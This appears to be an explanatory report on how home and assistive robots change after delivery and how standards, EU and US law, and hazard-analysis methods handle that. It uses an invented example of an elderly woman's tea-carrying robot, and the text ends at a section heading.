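# Keeping home and assistive robots safe as they learn and their surroundings change

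## Home robots that learn and the changes they meet

A home robot is a machine that moves around a private household, or handles things in it, largely under the control of its own software. An assistive robot does this work for someone who finds it hard to do alone because of age, illness or disability. Until recently, nearly every home robot people bought did one narrow job, such as vacuuming a floor or mowing a lawn. Newer robots have arms, take spoken requests and keep changing after delivery, because they learn from the people around them and their makers send them new software. A safety certificate describes one robot in the configuration that a laboratory tested, but anyone judging whether a robot is safe in a home has to consider that both its behavior and the household may be different in six months.

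### Which robots, and which of them are in homes

Vacuum cleaners and mowers are familiar home robots, and even they change a little in use. A vacuum cleaner, for example, redraws its map when someone moves the sofa. Wheeled helpers have one or two arms on a motorised base. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* (2026) describes one built by the American company Reflex that is two metres tall, has pincers for hands and takes in parcels at its maker's premises in Brooklyn. Feeding aids are arms that lift food to a person's mouth, and dressing aids guide a sleeve or trouser leg over a limb, so both work in contact with someone who may be unable to move away. Social companions mostly talk to people, remind them of things and keep them company. Humanoids have a head, arms and usually two legs, and their makers intend them for many chores.

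Humanoids get most of the publicity, and claims about how many are already in family homes need checking. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts worldwide shipments at roughly 2,500 in 2024 and cites a projection of around 82,000 for 2026, but still classes the humanoids that might tidy a home as prototypes. However, a product-liability lawyer writing on Mondaq in July 2026 described many of the humanoids then on offer as consumer products in use in homes.

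The best-known of these robots is NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid weighing 30 kilograms from 1X, a company with Norwegian roots and a factory in California. At its launch, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) offered it for $20,000, or $499 a month, with first deliveries in 2026. Six months later, 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) reported that customers had booked a year's production, 10,000 robots, in five days, and that the first units were going to the company's own staff for testing at home. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article of November 2026, notes that the bookings required a refundable deposit of $200. At the end of that month, Dagens PS's *Robotmiljonären köper lyxstuga för 89 miljoner*, a Swedish profile of the founder, found no confirmation that deliveries to customers had begun.

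Cheaper robots have come to market faster. The Chinese company PrimeBOT began delivering its Q1 and T1 personal robots on 1 October 2026, at prices from 19,999 yuan (about $3,000), and announced its 10,000th unit in November, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. That figure counts robots made, so it is unclear how many are in homes or whether they do any housework there. In San Francisco, the startup Nori sells the A3, a $1,688 robot that owners customise and teach themselves, and planned to assemble 100 of them in its autumn batch, according to Ghoshal (2026) in *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700*. Other firms have only plans. A Wuhan company planned to lend 100 humanoids to ordinary households from the third quarter of 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial*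 (2026). The co-president of the carmaker Xpeng said in Exame's *Robô humanoide da Xpeng* (2026) that the company would consider homes one to two years after its humanoid Iron succeeds in commercial settings, and he named children, older people and pets among the difficulties. Realbotix, which makes companion robots with silicone skin, is taking deposits for delivery in the second half of 2027.

Figure, another Californian company, ran the most detailed trial in unfamiliar homes. In September 2026 it sent humanoids into 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* (2026) reports that the robots had practised these tasks elsewhere, but that Figure collected no data in the test homes and did not change each task's model between houses. The robots finished the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with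 9% when they used an otherwise comparable model that had not first learned from the company's recordings of human behaviour. Figure reported these numbers itself, without independent review, and Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026) judged the 56% rate too low for everyday chores. The same article summarises a 2025 review of 41 studies on robots for older people, which found benefits for depression and quality of life but also concerns about usability and safety.

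### What can change inside the robot

The policy is the part of a robot's software that turns what the robot senses and what someone asks of it into movements. In many recent robots, the policy is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs movements. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the example of OpenVLA, which combines image features that are good for matching pictures to words with others that keep fine spatial detail. With both, the model may pick out the right mug and its handle, but it still lacks some physical information because a picture leaves the mug's weight and slipperiness uncertain.

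A robot's policy is only one of the parts that can change. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that keep improving after delivery, describes a robot in terms of five parts.

| Part | What it holds | Example of a change after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The rules, usually learned, that choose movements | A gentler grip after retraining |
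| Perception | The software that interprets sensor data and estimates where things are | Better recognition of a glass table |
| Memory | Skills, stored experience and learned models for predicting what happens next | A new skill for loading the dishwasher |
| Planning workflow | The way the robot splits a request into steps | A check that the door is open before setting off |
| Body model | Calibration, shape and the condition of sensors and motors, as the software represents them | A correction for a worn wrist joint |

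The survey represents the five parts together as a state, s, and a lasting change as s′ = E(s, e, θ), where e is the experience the robot has gathered since delivery, θ stands for the learning method's settings, and E is the procedure that produces the new state, s′. The parts depend on one another. For example, the policy may need to change before the robot can perform a new skill stored in memory.

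Two loops run at different speeds. In the fast loop, which takes milliseconds to seconds, the robot senses, chooses a movement and senses again while the five parts stay fixed. E alters the parts only in the slow loop, which takes hours to months. A robot that steers round a chair has not learned anything, because new observations changed its next movement but not its model or stored skills. An inspector who watches for an afternoon will mostly see the fast loop.

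Adaptation is any lasting change in a robot's behaviour after delivery that comes from its use, its user or its surroundings, and a learned change is one such adaptation. Nguyen and colleagues use a narrower notion, self-evolution, which also requires the robot to be able to start the exploration or revision itself. The wider term is more useful for safety, because a habit the owner taught can do as much harm as one the robot picked up unprompted. An update, by contrast, is a new software or model version that the manufacturer sends to robots already in use.

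### How a robot comes to change

The smallest changes affect only a robot's stored information, as when it corrects its map or remembers where the cups are. Gao and colleagues stress that such memory can grow without retraining the network. On NEO's launch page, its maker promises a memory that carries context from one conversation to the next.

A robot can store a learned preference in several places. It may keep the preference as a number, such as a preferred speed, which the policy looks up. It may instead train the policy to produce the preferred behaviour directly, which leaves no single number to inspect. Nguyen and colleagues classify one preference-learning method as changing the objective that steers the learning, rather than any of the five parts.

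Owners can also teach by demonstration. If NEO does not know a chore, the owner books a session in which a 1X employee guides the robot remotely. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* (2026) reports that customers can also demonstrate tasks themselves with a virtual-reality headset and controllers. A research system called LOTUS shows one way a robot might learn from such recordings. It cuts each demonstration into segments and compares each segment with the skills already in its library. If no existing skill is similar enough, LOTUS trains a new one. Otherwise, it uses the segment to refine the existing skill, so a lesson about one chore can change how the robot does another. A separate controller picks which skill to use at each moment.

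Retraining on the robot itself makes deeper changes, and it is already quick in laboratories. In the DayDreamer experiment, a four-legged robot learned to roll over, stand and walk in about an hour, then adapted to being pushed in ten minutes. HIL-SERL, a method for robot arms, starts from 20 to 30 demonstrations and lets a person correct the arm while it practises. The arms reached 100% success on their tasks within one to two and a half hours. Without the corrections, success was 49%, even with ten times as many demonstrations. Other methods limit how much can change. ResFiT, for example, freezes the trained policy and learns only a small correction on top of it. According to the survey, researchers increasingly favour small, reversible additions like this over changes to the main network.

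None of these is a household product, and the word "learns" in product descriptions gives a buyer little information. The Mondaq article describes Figure's third-generation robot as learning in real time, yet Figure ran its 30-home trial with fixed models. According to the NEO page, the robot will gain new skills with continued use and with every software update, but the page doesn't separate the two. An assessor has to ask the maker which part changes, when, and who prompts the change.

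The broadest source of change in a home robot is data from other people's homes. Each guided session with a NEO feeds the model that all NEOs share, according to SMARTmania, although owners may refuse to let 1X use their data. Before the pooled recordings change how any robot behaves, the maker trains a candidate model on them, tests it, releases it and then activates it on particular robots, each as a separate step.

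### A household over one year

In an invented example, a woman of 82 lives alone in a ground-floor flat, and in January her family buys her a mobile robot with two arms. Every afternoon it carries a mug of hot tea from the kitchen, along a short hall, to her armchair. It also brings her tablets every morning and evening, which a pharmacist has sorted into a weekly box. When the robot arrives, she walks unaided, the hall has a bare wooden floor, and no children come to the flat.

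In April she starts to use a walking frame. In June her daughter lays a rug in the hall. In September a four-year-old grandchild begins to visit. The woman has often complained that her tea arrives lukewarm, and has thanked the robot when it was quick. By autumn it has learned that she likes her tea brought quickly, and it carries the mug faster than it did in January.

This robot is more capable than NEO has been so far. SMARTmania reports that in one of NEO's first press trials, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher, with a person controlling it throughout. NEO's newer software still has trouble with pouring, and 1X initially blocks it from cooking at all.

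In such a household, the home, the people, the tasks and the robot can all change. The rug is a change in the home. The walking frame and the grandchild are changes in the people, though the frame is also another object for the robot to avoid. The faster delivery is a change in the robot, as a worn joint or an update would be. The tasks are nominally the same all year, but carrying tea over a rug and past a small child is harder than carrying it down an empty hall. Nguyen and colleagues instead group new objects, new tasks and new user needs under a "changing world". Distinguishing these four kinds of change helps with safety because a daughter knows when she has laid a rug, but nobody may notice a robot getting slightly faster each week.

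Only the robot's speed came from learning. The robot would still have encountered the frame, the rug and the child even if the manufacturer had frozen its software in January. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it now encounters.

A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as the hot tea, the moving arm or the wrong tablets. Risk is how likely a harm is, combined with how severe it would be. The tea is the same hazard in September as it was in January, at the same temperature, but its risk has risen because a spill is more likely at the higher speed and over the edge of the rug, and because a scald would injure a four-year-old more seriously than an adult. The operating conditions are the homes, people, objects and tasks for which someone has argued that the robot is safe. If the argument for this robot assumed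 bare floors, an adult who walks unaided, and tea carried at the January speed, then by September the household is outside those conditions in all three respects, although no component is faulty.

Seeing an accident is also not enough to identify its cause. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot whose gripper closes without securing a cup. Its estimate of the cup's position may be out of date, the grasp may be unsuitable, or the movement may have come too late. The cause is harder to find when several things change at once. Suppose that in October the woman finds tea on the hall floor. The rug, the new speed, a swerve around the walking frame or a wrist joint that has begun to wear could each have caused the spill, and the puddle would look the same in every case.

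## What a safety certificate covers

After the October spill, the woman's family would probably look for the robot's papers. The robot carries a CE mark, and its box contains a declaration of conformity, in which the manufacturer states that the robot meets European Union safety law. The family may also find a certificate from a testing laboratory that names a standard. The two documents look alike, but the manufacturer itself signs the declaration. NSAI (2025), Ireland's standards body, describes self-assessment as the general rule for machinery, with an outside body examining only the machines on a special list. A reader should therefore check first who signed the document, and then look for the model, the software version, the edition of the standard and the intended use. Without a software version, nobody can tell whether the document applies to the robot as it is now.

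### From intended use to the manual

In a conformity assessment, a manufacturer shows, alone or with an outside body, that a product meets the requirements that apply to it. The usual standard for home-help robots is ISO 13482, first published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) as *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). A manufacturer following the standard starts from the robot's intended use, identifies hazards, chooses protective measures, tests the result and writes a manual. Each stage depends on assumptions that a later change can invalidate.

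The intended use states what the robot is for, where it will be used, and with whom. Suppose the manufacturer of the example robot wrote "carrying items of up to two kilograms on level indoor floors for adults living at home". All the later work relies on that sentence, but the rug in June and the grandchild in September both fall outside it. The manufacturer still has to consider the child, because machinery safety practice also covers use that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, and a visit from a grandchild is foreseeable. A chore that the owner teaches the robot in its second year is harder to foresee.

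The manufacturer then lists the hazards, which the 2014 edition sorts into 15 groups, from battery charging and the robot's shape to navigation errors, and estimates the risk of each. This assumes that the list includes any harm that eventually happens, which is not certain. For example, the 2024 draft of the second edition puts extreme temperatures under the robot's emissions and carrying loads under stability, so someone has to think of a hot load, which belongs to both. The estimates also depend on assumptions about people's bodies. In 2014, ISO left more complete numbers for children, older people and pregnant women to future editions. The 2024 draft refers to a source for how fast parts of the body approach a machine, but a footnote still requires manufacturers to consider whether such figures suit older people and children.

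The manufacturer first tries to reduce each hazard through safer design, then adds safeguards, and uses warnings only for the risk that remains. For a robot that carries tea down a hall, a safer design might include a holder that keeps the mug upright. A safeguard might be a limiter that caps the robot's speed, and a warning might advise the owner to keep children out of the hall.

An electronic safeguard must also be reliable enough for the risk it controls. Under the draft, the manufacturer works out the required reliability from three estimates: how severe the injury would be, how probable the dangerous event is, and whether the person could avoid it. The result is expressed as a performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest), or as an equivalent grade called a safety integrity level. All three estimates depend partly on who is in the room. In January the woman could step aside, but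 with a walking frame she is slower, and a four-year-old may run towards the robot. By September the same speed limiter may no longer be reliable enough for the risk, even if it still works perfectly.

The laboratory then tests one configuration: a particular robot with a particular software version, certain settings, a certain load and a certain floor. Suppose it confirmed that the example robot, with an empty tray, stops in time at any speed up to its cap of 0.8 metres per second. In January the robot carried tea at 0.3 metres per second, and by September it had learned to do so at 0.5. Both speeds are below the cap. However, a robot that slows down at a steady rate a from speed v needs a braking distance of

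d = v² / 2a.

If the robot brakes at a gentle 0.5 metres per second squared to avoid spilling the tea, its braking distance grows from 9 centimetres to 25 at the faster speed it has learned. It also travels some distance before the brakes act. The learned speed is within the range the laboratory tested for collisions, but nobody tested the robot carrying hot tea at that speed. An assessor who checks only whether the robot has stayed under its certified maximum speed will miss this gap in the testing.

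Manufacturers describe the remaining risk in the instructions for use. A line such as "do not use on loose rugs" makes a family member responsible for keeping a technical assumption true, though they may never have read it. NSAI notes that the EU's new machinery rules allow digital manuals but require that non-professional users receive the main safety information on paper. The instructions won't warn about a habit the robot has yet to learn unless the manufacturer foresaw it.

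### ISO 13482 and its second edition

ISO 13482:2014 is a type-C standard, which means it deals with one kind of machine and takes precedence where it differs from a more general standard. It covers mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and robots that carry people, according to ISO's guidelines for applying it. The example robot is a mobile servant. The standard excludes toys, industrial robots, medical devices and anything that travels faster than 20 kilometres an hour (ISO, 2014).

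The medical exclusion is the most likely to affect assistive robots. If a company markets a feeding arm as compensating for a disability, European law may treat it as a medical device, which requires a different assessment and paperwork. The same hardware sold as a convenience may fall under ISO 13482. So a family comparing two similar arms has to check what each manufacturer claims its product is for.

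Following an ISO standard is voluntary, but in Europe it has legal value. The European edition, BSI's *BS EN ISO 13482:2014* (2014), offers "one means of conforming" to the basic safety requirements of the EU's 2006 Machinery Directive. Once the EU lists such a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a robot built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may choose another route, but must then show with its own evidence that the route is adequate.

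The planned second edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), has a wider title and covers professional as well as personal service robots. The draft removes the clauses on robots that carry people, treats wearable robots in much more detail, and adds clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and riding in lifts. It also adds a binding annex on how well safety functions must perform, whereas all the annexes of the 2014 edition are informative. The draft excludes cleaning robots and lawn mowers covered by specific appliance standards. An online catalogue that sells the draft lists vacuum cleaners and mowers among its applications, so the scope clause is a more reliable guide than a seller's summary.

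ISO registered the final draft of *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* for formal approval in July 2025. In mid-June 2026, ISO's catalogue still listed it in the approval phase, due to replace the 2014 edition. The testing company Intertek already uses the name "EN ISO 13482:2026" in a webinar notice titled *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, but the name alone does not establish that the edition has been published. If that name appears on a robot's papers, the buyer should ask the laboratory which text it tested against, since a final draft is not yet an international standard.

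Both versions treat autonomous decisions as a separate safety matter. The 2014 edition has a clause headed "Hazards due to incorrect autonomous decisions and actions", and the draft has an equivalent clause with parts on design, safeguards, information for users, and verification. Each clause is about a page long. Neither table of contents has an entry for learning, software updates or changes in behaviour after sale. A manufacturer can still deal with learning under autonomous decisions, because a robot that has learned to hurry may choose the wrong speed. Both introductions also extend the guidance to the robot's full life cycle, but in practice manufacturers decide through their own risk assessments how far a robot may drift from the tested version before it is tested again.

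The usual way to make a machine safe is to cut its power, but a humanoid robot balancing on two legs may then fall on someone. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls this the fail-passive gap and finds that none of the established machinery standards closes it. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to cover industrial robots that must balance actively, but not robots in homes. It will not appear before about May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026).

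### Lee's objection and the case for risk assessment

In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, argues that a home robot's safety cannot be a fixed property of the machine. The robot's behaviour changes what the person does, which in turn changes what the robot senses and does next. A collision test with a dummy does not reproduce the person's changes in behaviour. The woman in the example might get up earlier to meet a robot that now arrives sooner, or stop watching for it once she notices that it swerves round her frame.

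Lee accepts that ISO 13482 deals with hazard identification, risk assessment and intended use, and that related guidance includes hazards without contact, such as unpredictability. But he says binding criteria, test methods and enforcement are missing for the hazards that arise between person and robot. He also asks whose gait a committee takes as normal. Older adults are often the main intended users of care robots, but he says they have no systematic place in the groups that write the standard. *Redefining Safety in Light of Human-Robot Interaction*, a review of standards and regulations, had already urged policymakers to look beyond physical safety in 2021, before the current humanoids.

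In its introduction to the interview, the magazine goes further than Lee, claiming that the revision sets no limits and proposes no testing methods. That seems inconsistent with the 2024 draft, which has a section on verification and validation for most hazards, including autonomous decisions, as well as the binding annex on safety functions. Lee's narrower point still holds. A laboratory can measure a robot's braking distance exactly without learning how someone with a walking frame reacts when the robot brakes in front of her.

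A standard has good reason to ask for a risk assessment and leave many of the limits open. ISO argues in the draft that hazards vary with the type of robot, its purpose and how people install and operate it, so protective measures have to vary too. One fixed speed for carrying drinks would be needlessly slow for a lidded beaker and too fast for an open mug near a toddler. Fixed numbers also become outdated, and robots have changed a great deal in the twelve years the first edition has been in force. Lee himself rejects restricting robots to standard rooms and healthy adults, though that would be the easiest way to simplify testing. He calls children, visitors, pets and clutter the baseline of domestic life, and a single pass mark for all of them is difficult to write.

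However, an open standard lets two competent assessors reach different conclusions about the same robot, and the buyer sees the same certificate either way. A sensible compromise would be to fix the method and leave some of the limits open. The standard could list the kinds of people, movements and interruptions that every manufacturer must test, and require manufacturers to publish the results. NSAI's work programme already includes some of the groundwork, with a draft ISO test method for service robots travelling around humans and a project on how much physical contact a body can tolerate. Lee's interview contains no worked test, but it raises a useful question for whoever writes one: does the robot stay safe across the full range of human states it will meet?

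His complaint about enforcement is weaker, because standards committees cannot enforce anything. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea that standards are not law but that companies have to comply once customers or regulators demand certification. The practical importance of a missing test therefore depends on what the law requires before a robot goes on sale.

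### European law before sale

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. According to NSAI, there is no transition period, so manufacturers follow the Directive until 19 January and the Regulation from the next day. Robots lawfully on the market under the old rules may stay on the market. Two identical robots sold a few weeks apart could therefore have safety paperwork under different laws.

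A manufacturer first has to decide whether its robot counts as machinery. The Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment already covers them. This clearly excludes a vacuum cleaner with Wi-Fi, but the status of a two-armed helper is less clear. The EU commissioned the European version of ISO 13482 to support machinery law, which suggests that personal care robots count as machinery, but a manufacturer might argue that a robot for household chores is an appliance. The declaration of conformity shows which view the manufacturer took, because it lists the laws the manufacturer has applied.

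If the robot is machinery, the Regulation covers learning under the term "self-evolving behaviour". The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards from the way the robot's behaviour is meant to evolve, as far as they can be foreseen when the robot is put on the market. The control system must keep the robot within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the robot at any time. If software makes safety decisions, the manufacturer must also make it possible to record data about those decisions. The manufacturer of the example robot designed it to learn how people like their tea served, so it should have considered, before selling any, what would happen if someone preferred to be served quickly.

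Cristal Standards (2025) points out that the Regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour in technical terms. On a narrow reading, the term covers only robots that keep learning after sale. On a broad reading, it could also cover a neural network that the manufacturer trained once and then froze, because nobody wrote its behaviour by hand. Figure's trial robots, which ran fixed models in all 30 homes, would be covered only on the broad reading.

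A robot's learning requires outside assessment only when it is used to ensure a safety function. The list in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* covers safety components with self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". This is narrower than NSAI's summary, which gives the impression that any self-evolving system needs an outside assessor. A safety function is one whose failure would immediately increase the risk, such as detecting a person and stopping the arm. If the example robot relies on a learned model to recognise people and stop, an independent organisation known as a notified body has to assess that safety system. The robot may learn new speeds, routes and habits without any outside examination if a conventional scanner and a fixed limiter do the stopping. This is a strong incentive to keep learning out of the safety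 functions, and on the whole a good one. However, the learned tea speed gets no independent check, because it is a matter of preference.

A change after sale can trigger a new assessment if it is a substantial modification, meaning a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates a hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require new guards or protective devices that affect the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties, and Baker McKenzie (2025) expects this to make people who modify machinery assess the risk. If a shop replaced a robot's control software and removed its speed limit, that change could well qualify. The tea habit almost certainly does not, because the manufacturer planned for the robot to learn preferences, no person modified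 anything, and the faster trips require no new guard. European machinery law thus relies on the manufacturer's forecast before sale to deal with this learned change, and the rule on modification does not prompt a new assessment in September even if that forecast was poor.

The standards that should spell out these duties are late. Between March 2024 and March 2025, EU reviewers processed 243 requests to check machinery standards against the law and found 198 of them non-compliant, according to NSAI. Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on existing technical standards until new ones appear, and to consider the state of science and technology to limit their liability. This is a problem for makers of learning robots, because the existing standard has no heading for learning.

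The General Product Safety Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/988, has applied since December 2024 and covers consumer product risks that more specific EU laws do not. In judging whether a product is safe, manufacturers and authorities must take into account its "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" where the nature of the product requires it. This requirement is broader than the machinery rule on outside assessment because it applies whether or not the learning affects a safety function. The Regulation does not require an independent test. The manufacturer analyses the risk itself, and authorities can order a recall if the product turns out to be dangerous. The Regulation has its own rule on substantial modification, but it exempts changes that consumers make for their own use, so an owner who teaches a Nori robot a risky chore at home does not become its manufacturer.

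Until the summer of 2026, the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was due to add further requirements. A learned safety component in machinery would have counted as high-risk, with duties on data, record-keeping and human oversight. The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, amended both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex, where the high-risk duties do not apply directly. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that a manufacturer will in principle need no separate AI Act assessment. The move concerns only machinery, so a manufacturer that calls its robot an appliance cannot rely on it. For products that stay in Section A, the law postponed the high-risk duties by 12 months, according to the unofficial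 guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* adds that the European Commission may later limit the Act's reach in those sectors too.

Requiring one assessment instead of two saves manufacturers work and may lose little for robots that no longer learn. For robots that keep learning, the drawback is that a useful rule in the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. That rule requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified, except for changes that the provider set out in advance and had assessed at the start. The Machinery Regulation has no equally explicit rule for continued learning and only requires manufacturers to foresee it.

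### American rules, and what each regime would catch

In the United States, no federal agency approves a home robot before sale unless the robot is a medical device. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can set mandatory standards for consumer products, and manufacturers must certify that their products meet any that apply, but it has written none specifically for general-purpose home robots. Its main power applies after sale, when a company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or of an unreasonable risk of serious injury, must report it within 24 hours, and a recall may follow.

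In the United States, safety assessment before sale relies on voluntary standards such as UL 3300, which covers service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. No federal consumer law requires household robot makers to follow UL 3300, although Intertek presents it as a North American requirement, and retailers and insurers may well insist on it. Anyone relying on a UL 3300 certificate needs to check the software version, tested load and intended users it covers, as with a European certificate.

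In practice, the two systems differ in when learning gets considered. A European manufacturer has to consider it before sale and keep a record that an authority can later demand. In the United States, officials may first hear of a learned change from an injury report. Neither system has an authority monitor the robot as it learns, and product liability law governs compensation for anyone who gets hurt.

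The table applies each regime to three changes in the example robot, assuming that it counts as machinery in the EU.

| Regime | The robot learns to carry tea faster, below its certified maximum speed | The owner teaches it a new chore | Its person detector retrains itself at home, and the robot relies on it to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482, 2014 edition and 2024 draft | Only if the manufacturer assessed a hot load at the higher speed | Only if the chore lies within the assessed use | The detector is assessed as tested; no separate heading for later learning |
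| Machinery Regulation | Before sale, as a foreseeable change; no new check when it happens | Before sale, if foreseeable; the controls must keep the robot within its defined task | Yes, by a notified body before sale |
| General Product Safety Regulation | For risks that machinery law leaves open; recall possible | The same; the owner does not become the manufacturer | Little to add, since machinery law covers the detector |
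| AI Act after the Digital Omnibus | No | No | Not directly; machinery law governs |
| US consumer product rules | After sale, if it amounts to a reportable hazard | After sale, on the same condition | After sale, on the same condition; no compulsory outside test |

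## Finding the hazards of a changing home

Even if the example robot still carried the tea in September at the same speed as in January, the walking frame, the rug and the grandchild would each change what can go wrong in the hall. Someone has to think of these hazards before anyone can set limits or run tests. Engineers call this work hazard analysis, and they usually begin it early in the design, when they know roughly what the robot will do but have never seen the flats where it will work.

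### A list that nobody can finish

No analyst can list everything a robot will meet in a home. Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues explain in *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (2014) that nobody can prove such a list complete, because neither the robot's working life nor its surroundings has clear bounds. Analysts therefore try to cover every kind of hazard and use their own knowledge to supply examples. One kind is a loose object on the floor that moves under a wheel, such as a rug, a bath mat or a dropped cardigan.

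An incomplete list of hazards also makes risk calculations wrong. Harper and Caleb-Solly (2021) point out in *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems* that a calculated probability of failure is valid only if it includes all the hazards that contribute to it. If an analyst adds up the risks from ten hazards in a flat that has twelve, the total is too low, however accurate the ten estimates are.

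Harper and Caleb-Solly prefer to argue that the developer has reduced risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", a standard British law already recognises. The developer has to show, with evidence that does not depend on who did the work, that a competent safety engineer would not have found further hazards or further practical precautions. By that standard, a manufacturer could hardly defend overlooking a rug in a hall. The argument gives the analyst a reasonable point at which to stop the analysis, but Harper and Caleb-Solly accept that the remaining risk may still be too high, and they leave legislators to decide whether it is.

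### Starting from what the robot does

The older methods begin with the machine. One is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which came from the chemical industry. Analysts take each flow of material, energy or information across the system's boundary and apply guide words such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "late" to it. For the tea round, "more" might suggest that the robot moves too fast, and "late" might suggest that it stops after it should. SHARD, a version for software, has six guide words: omission, commission, early, late, coarse and subtle. A subtle error is a value that looks valid but is wrong, such as a mug position slightly too near the edge of the table.

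System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, begins with the losses that people want to prevent. The analyst diagrams who or what controls each process and what feedback they receive, then asks whether harm could follow from giving each command, withholding it, giving it at the wrong time, or ending it too soon or too late. A normally harmless command such as "continue down the hall" could injure a woman coming the other way with a walking frame. STPA can find hazards in which no part has failed, such as when someone lays a rug and the robot's map still shows a bare floor, but only if the analyst thinks of that change.

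Dogramadzi and her team at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory ran into this problem in 2011, when they spent six sessions applying SHARD to the design of a robot waiter. They found many internal failures, such as an arm that hits the table or a gripper that lets a cup slide. But they kept discussing the robot's surroundings, which the guide words did not cover. A robot that crosses a room too fast may knock over a chair or hit a child, and the team could not judge the severity without knowing which. The analysis identified only those outside features that were already part of the waiter's job. Dogramadzi and colleagues warn that a set of guide words can look so complete that manufacturers trust it too much.

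The team's starting assumptions also excluded some hazards from the analysis. The team assumed that the floor was flat, that drinks came in bottles or lidded cups, and that hot drinks needed no special treatment, although they listed the home as a place where the robot might work. An analyst who copied those assumptions for an open mug of tea would have ruled out scalding before the first session. The team applied the guide words to only part of the design because the full procedure takes so long, so the trial does not show how many hazards SHARD would have missed.

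### Starting from the surroundings

After this experience, the Bristol team proposed environmental survey hazard analysis, or ESHA. They distinguish mission tasks, which the robot exists to do, such as carrying tea, from non-mission tasks, which it has to handle because they arise where it works, such as getting past a sleeping cat. In ESHA, the analyst first surveys the features of the place and considers how the robot might interact with each, and only then turns to internal failures. The original guide words sort objects by how they would appear to the robot's sensors, for example as points or lines.

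*Building Safer Robots* (Woodman, Winfield and colleagues, 2012), from the same laboratory, gives some evidence that this adds something. It used a checklist of surroundings and users alongside SHARD. The checklist includes rugs that make wheels slip, curtains, children who climb on the robot, and deaf people who may not hear its voice. The analysis led to 22 software safety rules for a simulated robot that sorted parts. Seven of them came from the checklist, including rules about wet floors and unexpected changes in weight. The team wrote the checklist and did the analysis themselves, for one industrial task, so the proportion may be quite different in a home.

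ESHA has had only small trials. Harper and Caleb-Solly report generally positive comments from workshops, but most participants were robotics researchers and students rather than safety engineers. They also concede that they have no formal basis for claiming the original guide words are complete.

Dogramadzi and colleagues use "non-mission" for encounters that are foreseeable but infrequent. Harper and Caleb-Solly's examples from a café include pets, guide dogs and children who are not ordering anything. The term can mislead analysts working on home robots, because such encounters may be routine in a private flat, where the cat may sleep in the hall every afternoon and a carer may call twice a day. Analysts should therefore follow Lee in treating children, pets and visitors as ordinary conditions, and should add people with dementia. They should include all these groups even if the buyer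 is a healthy adult who lives alone. A visitor, for example, does not know which way the robot usually turns and may leave a bag in its path.

### Starting from the person

An analyst needs to assess the user's abilities as well as surveying the home. A survey of the flat in January might record one adult, and that entry would still be correct in December even if she could no longer walk unaided. Wherever safety depends on something she does, the analyst considers whether she can notice what is happening, understand it, remember what to do and act in time.

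Some of this is simple arithmetic. If the robot moves at speed v and the woman needs time t to step aside, it travels a distance

d = v × t

while she does so. With illustrative times of one second in January and four seconds with the frame, a robot moving at 0.3 metres per second covers 0.3 metres and then 1.2 metres. A robot that relies on her to make room has to give her four times as much warning, although neither its speed nor the hall has changed.

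Dementia makes such estimates less reliable, because a person may manage well in the morning and poorly in the evening. She may forget what the robot is, say yes to a question she has not understood, or take her tablets twice. A written warning gives her little protection if she cannot remember it. An analysis of her average day would miss these problems, so the analyst should also work through a bad day.

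Researchers have paid less attention to such changes than to collisions. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies of humanoid safety and found that most concentrate on physical safety. The call for papers *Assuring Safety for Assistive Robots in Health and Social Care* identified a need for more research on how progressive conditions affect a robot's safety as a person's physical and cognitive abilities change. A hazard search that starts from the person is unlikely to identify a weak gripper, and it depends on health information that a family may not have noticed or may not want to share.

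### When a reminder is a safety function

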